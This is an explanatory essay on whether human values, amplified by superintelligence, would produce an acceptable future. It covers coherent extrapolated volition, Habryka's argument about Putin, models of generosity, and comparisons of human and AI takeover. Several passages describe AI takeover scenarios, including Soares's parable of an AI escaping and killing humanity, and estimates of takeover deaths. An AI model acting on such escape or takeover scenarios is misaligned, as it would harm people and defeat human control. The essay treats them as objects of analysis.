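# Would Amplified Human Values Be Good Enough?

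## What the claim says and what counts as good enough

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at almost everything, from physics to politics. Most writing about the dangers of such systems focuses on whether their builders could control their goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, predicts in its position paper *The Problem* (2024) that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. The usual fear is that training could accidentally give a system *alien values*, meaning goals with no particular resemblance to human ones.

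Even if the builders succeed in giving a superintelligence human values, or in making it serve a human who has them, we can still ask whether the future would be good. Some writers claim that if ordinary human values were backed by far more power, intelligence and time to think than any human has had, and no rival could intervene, they would in most cases lead to a future that people today could accept.

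*Humanlike values* here means the whole mixture found in ordinary people: self-interest, affection, sympathy, pride, cruelty and a sense of fairness. *Amplified* means that whoever holds these values has extra power, intelligence and time, and no rivals.

### A machine with human drives, or a human with a machine

The claim covers two situations. In one, engineers build an AI with humanlike motivations, perhaps by working out which innate drives in the brain give rise to compassion and moral feeling and installing versions of them. This AI answers to no one and acts on its own motivations, and the hope is that these are roughly those of a decent person. In the other, a person or small group commands an obedient superintelligence, whose own motivations matter only insofar as they affect its obedience.

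In the first situation, accurate copying is difficult. Neuroscientists may only partly understand the relevant circuits, and the machine will probably have no human body or childhood, so in some respects it will fall outside the human range however careful its makers are. Its makers could also try to improve on the original, for instance by reducing the pleasure people take in a rival's misfortune, but nobody can yet say what else would change.

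The second situation avoids this, since the values belong to an actual person. The machine can be arbitrarily strange as long as it does what it is told. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. But a biological person stays in command, and that person can be vain and is free to ignore good advice. History is also much better evidence about this case, because there have been many powerful humans and so far no machines with human drives.

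### What a person would want on reflection

Defenders of the claim judge a person's values, including a ruler's, by what that person would want after learning more and thinking for a long time, not by an impulsive wish. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the standard account. It starts with a man called Fred.

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would obey him without helping him. His *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was.

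The correction is trivial with two boxes but hard with a question like "what should a superintelligence do?", so Yudkowsky needs a procedure, which he calls the *dynamic*. An AI takes a detailed model of Fred's mind, adds its own knowledge, and works out what a changed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky describes the changes one at a time.

First, Fred *knew more*, as in the diamond case. Second, he *thought faster*. Fred might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, when another week of thought would have shown him a simpler way that he would prefer. Yudkowsky extends this step to include thinking smarter.

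The third change, that Fred *were more the person he wished he was*, matters most morally. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. So killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition. This works because Fred already wanted to stop hating. If he were proud of his hatred, the procedure would have no such wish to extrapolate from, and much of the dispute over amplified human values is about how many people are like that.

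The fourth condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. The AI should model them as they would develop in one another's company, rather than alone "in a padded cell", because social life is part of what makes people nice. Two further clauses are recursive. The person's own wishes determine which of their desires the procedure counts, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky also names three quantities the AI would use to judge how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, where the extrapolated Fred might want any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to today's Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the reasons, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks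 a human helping another human should stay at short distance, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him.

The process described so far yields one person's *extrapolated volition*. The word *coherent* in *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) refers mainly to the next step, in which the AI combines the volitions of all humanity and acts where they agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It also takes less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, gives an example. Nearly everyone, however far extrapolated, would want not to become paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but they might never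 agree on pizza toppings, so the AI leaves toppings alone.

Writers often use "CEV" for both the individual and the combined version. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), which sparked much of the recent argument, is about what one man would want on reflection, and a commenter objected to the title for that reason. The objection matters because the combined version has protections that the individual one lacks. On Arbital's account, a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since few people would get much out of continuing it, but a single ruler's volition contains no such minority.

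Combining volitions can go wrong in its own way, though. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a bad case. People bargain over the future, and if talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, any other dictator would create heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can demand every resource in exchange for not creating hell, and the rest are better off agreeing.

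The dynamic has no agreed mathematical definition. One commenter on Habryka's essay, who had worked on proposals of this kind, objected that without one it makes little sense to ask whether a given person's volition is good. That seems too strong for cases like Fred's boxes, where the right answer is obvious, but the objection is hard to dismiss for a ruler who has spent ten thousand years changing his own mind.

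### The thesis that the claim answers

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also gives an early example of the worry that the claim is meant to answer. An AI trained to make humans smile, he wrote, might end up with a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. In a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile," he generalized the point into the thesis of the *fragility of value*, which holds that human values have many parts and that a future shaped by all but one of them can lose nearly everything that made it worth having. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

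*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, presents a simple version of a related idea, in which the value of a future is the *product* of many factors instead of their sum. If ten factors are each 0.9, the future's value is about 0.35, and if any factor is zero, the future is worth nothing.

The appeal to humanlike values is a reply to this. An ordinary person already has a capacity for boredom, along with friendship, humour and the rest, so a machine that faithfully copies or obeys a person gets the whole set without anyone having to write the list. (Whether small differences between one human and another are fragile in the same way is a separate dispute.)

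### Better than empty, acceptable, near-best

To judge whether a future is good enough, we can score an empty universe at 0 and a near-best future at 1, with futures of vast suffering below 0. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the values in between using gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin flip between a near-best future and extinction. Their "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and they count a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of that future's value.

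People use at least three standards to judge whether a future on this scale is good enough. A future can be *better than empty*, which only requires a score above 0. It can be *acceptable*, meaning that people survive and most beings have lives worth living, even if a much better future was possible. Or it can be *near-best*.

An example from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows how the tests differ. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This future is better than empty and far more than acceptable, but whether it is near-best depends on what one values. Someone who mainly cares that people can live as they choose may well put it at least halfway up the scale. Someone who adds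 up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives will not, because a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a future confined to one solar system. On that view, a common-sense utopia that never spread beyond the solar system would be only about a billionth of the way up the scale.

By the definition of the scale, anyone who scores common-sense utopia below 0.6 should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't make it right to take one on other people's behalf.

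The three tests also differ in more than how demanding they are. Suppose a future had all the happiness of common-sense utopia, but blissful AIs had replaced all the people. Some utilitarians would rate this future at least as highly as the original, but it fails the test of acceptability because no people are left. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining such a future and warns that they might risk human extinction to get it.

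Others think even the lowest test is hard to pass, because they give suffering extra weight. MacAskill weights suffering roughly four to ten times as heavily as happiness. One commenter on Habryka's essay would rather no future came into existence than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as is physically possible. Another, Thane Ruthenis, rated a Putin in control of advanced AI as worse than extinction. *CEV*, a suffering-focused utilitarian critique, allows that humanity's extrapolated volition might turn out worse than a universe of paperclips, which could contain far less suffering.

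Many disagreements about amplified human values look different once we separate the tests people are using. Habryka thinks that even a future shaped by what Putin would want on reflection would very likely be better than an empty universe or one run on inhuman values. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will achieve less than a tenth of its possible value. Both can be right, because Habryka is comparing the future with those two bad outcomes and MacAskill is comparing it with the best possible one. MacAskill's illustrative numbers give humanity an 80% chance of survival and value surviving futures at 0.1, where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing all extinction risk would then add 0.02 to the future's expected value, while making surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.72. Most of the value at stake for MacAskill therefore comes from improving futures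 that may already pass Habryka's test.

Other disagreements remain after this sorting because both sides are arguing about the same test. In the discussion around *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse*, one side held that nearly all the gain comes from getting any utopia instead of extinction, and that getting the right one matters far less. The other side replied that some people's utopias might be worse than death by other people's standards.

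### Who, how chosen, with whom, and when

Whether amplified human values would be good enough depends on at least four facts that the phrase "human values" leaves out. One is whether the person amplified is kind, average or sadistic. Another is how that person came to be in the position. A lottery would usually pick someone unremarkable, whereas a struggle for power favors people with the traits needed to win it. Habryka argues that such struggles select mostly for competence and only a little for wickedness. A commenter answered that this competence is skill at keeping rivals from uniting, and that it can't be separated from the rest of a person's character. If a machine with human drives is amplified instead, its designers do the selecting, whether they mean to or not.

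It also matters whether anyone shares the power. A lone ruler doesn't have to bargain, but members of a group who can block one another do, and the most callous of them may be unable to get much done.

The last variable is whether the powerful reflect before they act. An extrapolated volition is what someone *would* want after reflection, but owning a superintelligence doesn't force anyone to reflect. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this in a comment on Habryka's essay, arguing that people dislike changing their minds and that Putin might not listen to an AI that told him his convictions were wrong. Habryka replied that Putin understands the value of being smarter and would have centuries to become so, and that he would have to make an effort not to change. But a ruler can become smarter without questioning his aims, and an early decision may lead to *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can displace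 one set of values or rulers anymore.

The main positions differ over these variables as well as over the tests. Optimists such as Habryka hold that almost anyone's values, given real reflection, would lead to a future well above 0. A more cautious group claims only that human values are a better bet than alien ones. Some critics argue that values which look alike in daily life diverge once a superintelligence pursues each to the limit. Others argue that people are decent largely because other people can stop them, so unchecked power would make them less decent. Those who put suffering first believe that the worst rulers could do more harm than kind ones could do good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a pleasant future would probably miss most of what was possible.

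## The case that most people would use great power well

The fullest statement of the optimists' case is *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, which deliberately takes a hard example. If the case holds for a ruler with Putin's record, it should hold more easily for an ordinary person. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote the piece quickly in April 2026 for a writing residency and hoped someone would one day argue the point better.

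Habryka imagines a Putin who has everything he wants, faces no threat to his rule, goes through an extrapolation like Fred's, and has a powerful AI loyal enough to warn him off stupid mistakes. Habryka concedes that most realistic ways Putin might come to run the world would lack these conditions and go much worse, and he doesn't defend those.

If the conditions are met, he expects a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways and have stories that are interesting in the way human stories are. These beings might be copies of the ruler, his descendants, or strange new minds. In the comments, he says he is more than 90% confident of this in Putin's case.

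Habryka's claim is narrower than its title suggests. He doesn't assume moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. He expects that most animals and most AI systems, if made wiser and given all they needed, would end up with values very far from ours, and he allows that humans might diverge radically from one another too. But he denies that the traits people call evil corrupt a person's reflection so badly that the result would be worse than extrapolating the values of a random non-human mammal, or of a current chatbot left to itself. He would still prefer his own values to Putin's, and he thinks it might be right to destroy the prize rather than give it to someone who had endangered everyone to win it. In practice, he is arguing against the view that America must race to build superintelligence in case China builds one loyal to Xi Jinping. He thinks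 racing is a bad trade if it makes it more likely that nobody's values survive.

### Harm as the price of staying in power

Habryka draws on political science to explain why rulers do so much harm. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) argue that leaders of every kind do whatever keeps them in office, and care about their subjects only when they have to. The most important factor is the size of the *winning coalition*, the group whose support a leader can't do without. An American president needs about 35 million votes. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith asked who really mattered to Kim Jong-il, then the ruler of North Korea, people disagreed over whether it was seven or eight men.

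A leader who needs millions of supporters can't afford to bribe them one by one, so he has to offer things that benefit the public at large. A leader who needs eight can simply pay them, and he gets the money from everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith turn this into five rules for staying in power:

- Depend on as few people as possible.
- Choose them from a large pool, so that each knows he is replaceable.
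- Tax everyone else as heavily as you can without stopping them from working.
- Pay your supporters well.
- Never be generous to the public at your supporters' expense.

Robert Mugabe kept paying Zimbabwe's senior officers through famine and cholera. When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the ruling general, Than Shwe, resold foreign aid abroad. He also had soldiers drive survivors out of the monasteries and schools where they had taken shelter and back into the flooded areas, because people who gather can organise. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Julius Caesar broke the last rule by trying to ease the people's debts, and the friends who held those debts killed him.

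On this theory, a kind man who took over Than Shwe's job would have faced the same pressures, and if he had ignored them, someone less kind would have replaced him. So a dictator's cruelty may be better evidence about the job than about what he would do if he were free to choose. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys the lying, the fake elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. Putin probably loves being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for that, and their suffering probably makes them admire him less. If his position were completely safe, he would lose much of his reason to do harm. Habryka says that merely giving Putin more power would be different, because he would still have generals to fear.

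The usual reply is that habits persist after the reasons for them are gone. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #165*, argues that means turn into ends over time because this is an efficient way for human brains to work. Someone who has used domination as a tool for decades may come to want it for its own sake. Habryka, answering a commenter who had made a similar point, argued that people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone otherwise, and try not to let accidents of their past determine their values, so enough reflection should weaken a desire that someone acquired through their work.

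History doesn't settle this. Another commenter on Habryka's essay pointed out that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the checks on them fell away, the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. But Stalin's Politburo might still have turned on him, and Kim Jong-il still had to satisfy his seven or eight men. No ruler has ever been safe from both coups and old age. Hereditary monarchs who lived under little pressure are perhaps the closest test. A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, looked at some of them and thought that about half had ruled well and that the nobles around them had controlled the rest. The commenter's review was informal and didn't list the monarchs, and Habryka's argument needs a better record than half.

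The theory also gives cause for worry, because a ruler with an obedient superintelligence needs no winning coalition. He doesn't have to rob the public to pay his generals, but he doesn't need a healthy or educated public either. As one commenter on Habryka's essay observed, even dictators today need most people to be in reasonable working order, and that stops being true once machines do all the work. Perfect security therefore removes a ruler's need to look after people as well as his need to hurt them. How he treats them then depends entirely on what he wants for its own sake, which can't be predicted from *The Dictator's Handbook* because its theory covers what rulers do under pressure.

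### What the ruler would want for its own sake

Habryka's evidence is mostly everyday observation. Putin and Xi have friends. They almost certainly love some people and wish them well, share most people's sense of beauty, and would like to see their countries prosper. They probably spend most of their days on mundane concerns. Habryka expects struggles for power to select mostly for competence, so he guesses that Putin is only at about the 90th percentile for evil, with hundreds of millions of people worse than him.

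He also thinks people reliably overestimate how bad their enemies are. Someone who has done terrible things in one part of life seems terrible in every part, and true-crime podcasts do well by exaggerating the depravity of their subjects. Every nation believes its enemies' leaders are evil and its own are just. People would believe this whatever the leaders were like, so the belief is poor evidence about them.

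That is a fair warning about bias, but it doesn't show how many people a ruler cares about. Mowshowitz proposes a harder test than having friends. He asks whether Putin would prefer a stranger to be happy rather than miserable if the stranger were no use to him, and even if the stranger's happiness lowered Putin's relative standing. Mowshowitz thinks the answer today is probably no. One commenter on Habryka's essay guessed that Putin cares at least slightly about ethnic Russians, but wouldn't say the same of every world leader.

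Habryka replies to the worry about indifference that a ruler who cared nothing for some kind of being would have no reason to create any. He says something similar about farming, where he expects the ideal source of meat to be a process that can't suffer. This works for beings who don't exist yet, but it is less reassuring for the eight billion people already alive, since an indifferent ruler might have other uses for the land and energy that sustain them.

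Habryka takes the case of hatred most seriously. Suppose the ruler hates a man called Bob. He could keep Bob alive on Earth and torture him for eternity, and do the same to thousands of other enemies. That would be horrible, but these enemies would be far fewer than the happy people who could fill galaxies. For the torture to outweigh those happy lives, the ruler would have to create trillions of copies of Bob and believe that hurting a copy hurts Bob. Habryka thinks few people could combine that kind of fanaticism with the work of running a country.

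A commenter replied that people who hate someone aren't so calculating. A man obsessed with Bob might be furious that Bob couldn't suffer any more, and might start making copies of Bob because nothing else was left to try. Habryka said this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse after reflection. The commenter answered that the hater might anticipate this and arrange his reflection so that Bob could never benefit from it.

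Thane Ruthenis challenged a different premise, arguing that a very selfish ruler's goodwill might also have a limit. He might keep a small circle of people around him, living and dying at his whim, and store the rest of the universe's resources to prolong his own life. That future would then contain about as much good as bad. Habryka replied that the vast majority of people want children and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos. His argument therefore requires that goodwill keep growing as resources grow and that hatred stop growing at some point.

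### How cheap kindness gets

There is an economic reason to expect people to give more as they get richer. Once someone has run out of good ways to spend money on themselves, even a weak wish to help others can be enough for them to give away the rest. A ruler with a superintelligence could also help without any effort, by asking it for ways to improve people's lives and choosing among them.

A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose a person has wealth *W*, spends *c* on themselves and gives away the rest, and chooses *c* to make this quantity as large as possible:

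ln(*c*) + *a*(*W* − *c*)

The logarithm means that each doubling of the person's own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. When they already spend *c* on themselves, one more unit adds about 1/*c*. Each unit spent on others adds *a*, however much the person has already given. The person therefore spends on themselves until 1/*c* falls to *a*, at *c* = 1/*a*, and gives away the rest.

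Someone with *a* = 0.001 is not generous. When they are spending one unit on themselves, they value another unit for themselves a thousand times as much as a unit for others. But they never spend more than 1,000 on themselves, so they give away nothing with a wealth of 500, half with 2,000, and 99.9% with 1,000,000. If *a* were a thousand times smaller, they would spend up to a million on themselves and still give away 99.9% of a billion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, estimates that whoever makes society's decisions after the arrival of advanced AI will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. At that level of wealth, the size of *a* hardly affects the share they give away, as long as *a* is above zero.

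The result depends on the assumption that goodwill doesn't taper. Suppose instead that it tapers in the same way as self-interest, with a weight of 0.01:

ln(*c*) + 0.01 × ln(*W* − *c*)

The person now stops when 1/*c* equals 0.01/(*W* − *c*), so the gift is always a hundredth of what they spend on themselves. That is 0.99% of their wealth, however rich they become.

| Wealth | Gift if goodwill doesn't taper (*a* = 0.001) | Gift if goodwill tapers (weight 0.01) |
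|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 20 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 (99.9%) | 9,901 (1%) |
| 1,000,000,000 | 999,999,000 (99.9999%) | 9,900,990 (1%) |

The person whose goodwill tapers is the more generous of the two from a wealth of 500 up to about 1,010. So we can't tell from how people behave on ordinary incomes which of them would give away a galaxy, and we might even pick the wrong one.

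Real people probably have some of each kind of goodwill. Enough money could fully satisfy a wish to end hunger in one's home town, and perhaps also a wish to see one's country prosper, which is one of the motives Habryka credits to Putin. No amount of money could fully satisfy someone who thinks the billionth happy life matters as much as the first, but not many people talk that way about strangers. The desire for grandchildren that Habryka mentions does keep growing with each generation, but it is about one's own family.

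How much this matters depends on whether the standard is an acceptable future or a near-best one. If total resources were a million times what they are now, 1% of them would be ten thousand times everything people have today, enough for everyone alive to live splendidly. A ruler whose goodwill tapers could therefore produce an acceptable future, though it would fall far short of a near-best one on any view that adds up wellbeing across all lives. The danger to an acceptable future comes from a ruler who has no goodwill at all, or who uses the other 99% to do great harm.

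### Wants that never run out

Forethought accepts that vast wealth will probably raise the share of resources that people spend on others. It doubts that people will spend most of their resources this way, because selfish wants needn't taper off either. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Some wants are *positional*, meaning that they are about having more than someone else, such as a bigger galactic art installation than a rival's.

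In the model, this adds a term *s* × *c*, so each unit of the person's own spending brings a fixed extra satisfaction *s*. If *a* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.0005, the person's own spending stops at 2,000 instead of 1,000, and a very rich person still gives nearly everything away. But if *s* is 0.002, they never give anything, however rich they are. Once someone is rich enough, almost all their wealth goes to the strongest want that doesn't taper. It is therefore no longer enough for goodwill to be above zero; it has to be stronger than every other want that doesn't taper, including any taste for cruelty that doesn't taper.

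A sole ruler would at least have no rival in the cosmos to outbuild. But he could still want much higher status than his subjects, and the easiest way to get it is to keep theirs low.

Forethought also looks at how much the very rich give now. It puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. If that earns 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought adds that the share people give to charity barely rises with wealth and may even fall within rich countries. It cautiously concludes that greater wealth alone won't make people much more generous.

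The 6% doesn't depend much on the assumed rate of return. At 3% the share would be about 10%, and at 7% it would be about 4.5%. Its implications for someone with absolute power are less clear. Billionaires presumably don't spend most of the other 94% on themselves. Much of it stays invested, which suggests that their appetite for personal luxuries does taper and that they keep the money for some other reason.

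Billionaires may hold on to their wealth to keep control. A founder who gives away shares also gives away votes in the company, which competitors could exploit. Rulers in *The Dictator's Handbook* are in a similar position, because they can't safely be generous while they have a position to defend. A ruler with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to hold back. Billionaires may also be waiting to give. Forethought itself notes that altruists have a reason to save, because invested money can help more people later. At 5% a year money doubles in about fourteen years, so a billionaire who means to give everything away at eighty may look ungenerous at sixty. A ruler who never aged, however, could postpone the gift forever. Finally, billionaires may not yet be rich enough to give much away. If someone's goodwill is faint enough, the model's stopping point could lie well beyond any fortune that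 exists today.

Other differences suggest that the 6% is too high. Some philanthropy buys status, such as a name on a hospital wing, and a ruler whom everyone already has to praise would gain little from that. Billionaires also can't yet buy an extra thousand years of life or a million copies of themselves. Forethought expects new technology to give people more ways to spend money on themselves, which would leave less for everyone else.

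Billionaires are therefore a weak guide to what an absolute ruler would do, though their record is evidence against the idea that people become generous as soon as they have more than they can use. The 6% is also an average, which could hide large differences between people. If every billionaire gives about 6%, a ruler drawn from among them might reliably set aside a modest share of the universe for others, which could be plenty for an acceptable future. But the average would be the same if one in seventeen gave away everything and the rest gave nothing, and then there would be a sixteen in seventeen chance that the ruler would set aside nothing.

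## Whether human values beat alien ones as the goals of a superintelligence

Even if most rulers would set aside nothing for other people, a superintelligence that has human values or obeys a human could still be a better bet than the AI that would otherwise take control. That AI might have goals nobody chose. Someone can accept this comparison without thinking that Putin's extrapolated volition is any good.

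The claim that human values are better goals for a superintelligence than alien ones is easy to defend if alien goals lead to futures about as valuable as an empty universe, and human rulers seldom produce anything worse than that. But some think an AI with unintended goals might still produce something of value, and others think the humans most likely to seize power could make the future worse than an empty universe.

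### What alien goals would leave behind

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that alien goals would yield nothing of worth. The piece is part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answers people who find it parochial to prefer humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for success), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans also took the place of earlier species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

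Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome strange alien civilisations, and that locking in the values of 21st-century humans forever would be dystopian. Their standard is *cosmopolitan*, meaning that they care about the welfare of any mind, whatever it is made of and however foreign its tastes. They think a hastily built superintelligence would fail even this standard. It might not be conscious, and if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, it would probably take the resources that other civilisations needed and stop new ones from arising. So even someone who values a variety of minds has good reason to keep absolute power from most of them.

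Soares illustrates this with a parable in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). An AI engineer doubts that the AI will have simple goals, and is glad, because he values complexity. Then the AI escapes, burns every human for fuel, dismantles the Sun, and moves on to other stars, where it burns alien children too. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances, because these satisfy drives that it picked up in training. The shows have the complexity that the engineer valued, since no two puppets talk alike, but nobody is watching them and the AI itself has never felt anything.

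The parable is a good argument against the idea that complex goals are enough. It doesn't show that a real AI would lack feelings or want endless puppet shows, since Soares assumes both in the story. *Being nicer than Clippy* observes that misaligned AIs in discussions like Yudkowsky's often resemble utilitarians who want to fill the universe with one thing, but an AI whose wants could be fully satisfied wouldn't need every galaxy.

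In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, but that rushing would destroy the benefits and kill everyone. They want even good people to wait until humanity knows how to build one properly, rather than hurry to build it first.

### Whether an AI would care about us a little

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, objected in the comments on Soares's post to the part of the parable in which the AI burns everyone. He pointed out that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power at all. People care a little whether actual cows get what they want, which is different from liking the look of cows. An AI that cared about us to the same small degree might leave us alone, because it would give up so little by doing so. The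 Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so an AI that controlled the galaxy could leave us the Sun and lose at most a hundred-billionth of its stars.

Christiano was objecting to overconfidence. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he wanted society to avoid a takeover. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the book's online material, makes the stronger claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. If an AI has no use for us, our survival depends entirely on whether it cares about us.

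As Christiano understood Yudkowsky's reasoning, human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Aliens might have a 5% chance of developing kindness in a similar way, and an AI practically none. Christiano found this unconvincing because it assumes from the start that kindness is very unusual, when the only intelligent species anyone has seen turned out to be at least a little kind.

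Soares doubted that humans have the sort of kindness Christiano meant. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. He also thought that humans who met very alien minds would struggle to help them without ruining them, as someone could ruin a teenager by giving him the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. Christiano replied that ordinary people would ask the aliens about the plan, hear that they hated it, and try something else. Another commenter said that anyone worried about ruining an alien could leave it alone.

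A different commenter expected concern for existing beings to disappear under enough reflection. He thought he would probably end up caring more about the minds that could exist than about those that happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano answered that this was a claim about humans, and that he didn't believe people would stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to think. Either view poses a problem for the claim that human values beat alien ones, since a human ruler could also lose kindness to the weak if reflection dissolves it, and an AI that started with a trace of kindness might keep it if kindness can survive reflection.

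A trace of human feeling in an AI might not be good, though. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of concern for weak creatures wouldn't also have a trillionth of other human desires, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. He thought he might prefer that such an AI kill everyone. Christiano accepted that an AI's wishes for humans could conflict with our own, and said he was only disputing the idea that it wouldn't care either way.

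### Whether the AI's own success could be worth something

An AI that spared Earth might give people there an acceptable future, but it would use nearly all the resources for its own projects. In a 2018 post, Christiano asked when those projects might be good in themselves. He called an AI a *good successor* if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an *aligned* AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want, and a 10% chance of extinction.

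Christiano warned against imagining AIs as our children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange art. He said they might be more like corporations, and an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit in its own strange way. His most hopeful example was a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of Earth. People could give it control if it proved nice. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* explains that the test would be whether it would make the same offer to a civilisation it had simulated itself. But these creatures would be products of Earth's own evolution, which makes them much less alien than an automated PepsiCo. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected that anyone willing to give them the universe was hoping they would share our values anyway.

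Christiano reluctantly guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value people lose by failing to align them. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He preferred an aligned AI in any case, because it would give people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

The researcher Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to the AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing. On this view, whether humans or AIs get what they want doesn't matter in itself. Human control is better only if it leads to more conscious, happy beings, and Barnett doubts that it would.

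One of Barnett's reasons is that consciousness may be common among complex minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. An AI that made paperclips might enjoy making them, as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Barnett also doubts that humans are much good at promoting happiness. Few are total utilitarians, they mostly bring conscious beings into existence to use them, as with farm animals, and they tend to want wild habitats left alone. He expects rich humans to spend most of their resources on themselves. The number of conscious AI workers would then depend on whether they were cheaper than unconscious ones, which has little to do with who is in charge.

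Barnett concludes that aligning AI may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. But he thinks it is clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares about the people alive today or about the survival of the human species.

Barnett's argument is weakest where it relies on happiness arising as a by-product. In a comment under his own post, Christiano argued that someone who doesn't like what an AI wants shouldn't expect much value from it by accident, because nobody would be trying to produce any. Suppose resources devoted to making happy lives produce a thousand times as much happiness as the same resources used for anything else. A human civilisation that devoted 1% of its resources to happy lives would produce 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 units of happiness, against 1 unit for an AI civilisation that devoted none. But deliberate cruelty could produce suffering just as efficiently. If the humans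 used that 1% to make others suffer, their total would be about −9, far below the AI civilisation's 1.

### Kind machines and spiteful humans

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares a person or small group using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

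Davidson begins with how humans and AIs acquire their character. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness in many small ways during their lives. AI developers can choose what to reward. A model first learns from human writing, including the nasty parts, but its developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which favour answers that seem helpful and kind. Society tries something similar with humans, but it can't watch them constantly or see their thoughts. He thinks the difference already shows, and describes current models as much nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people.

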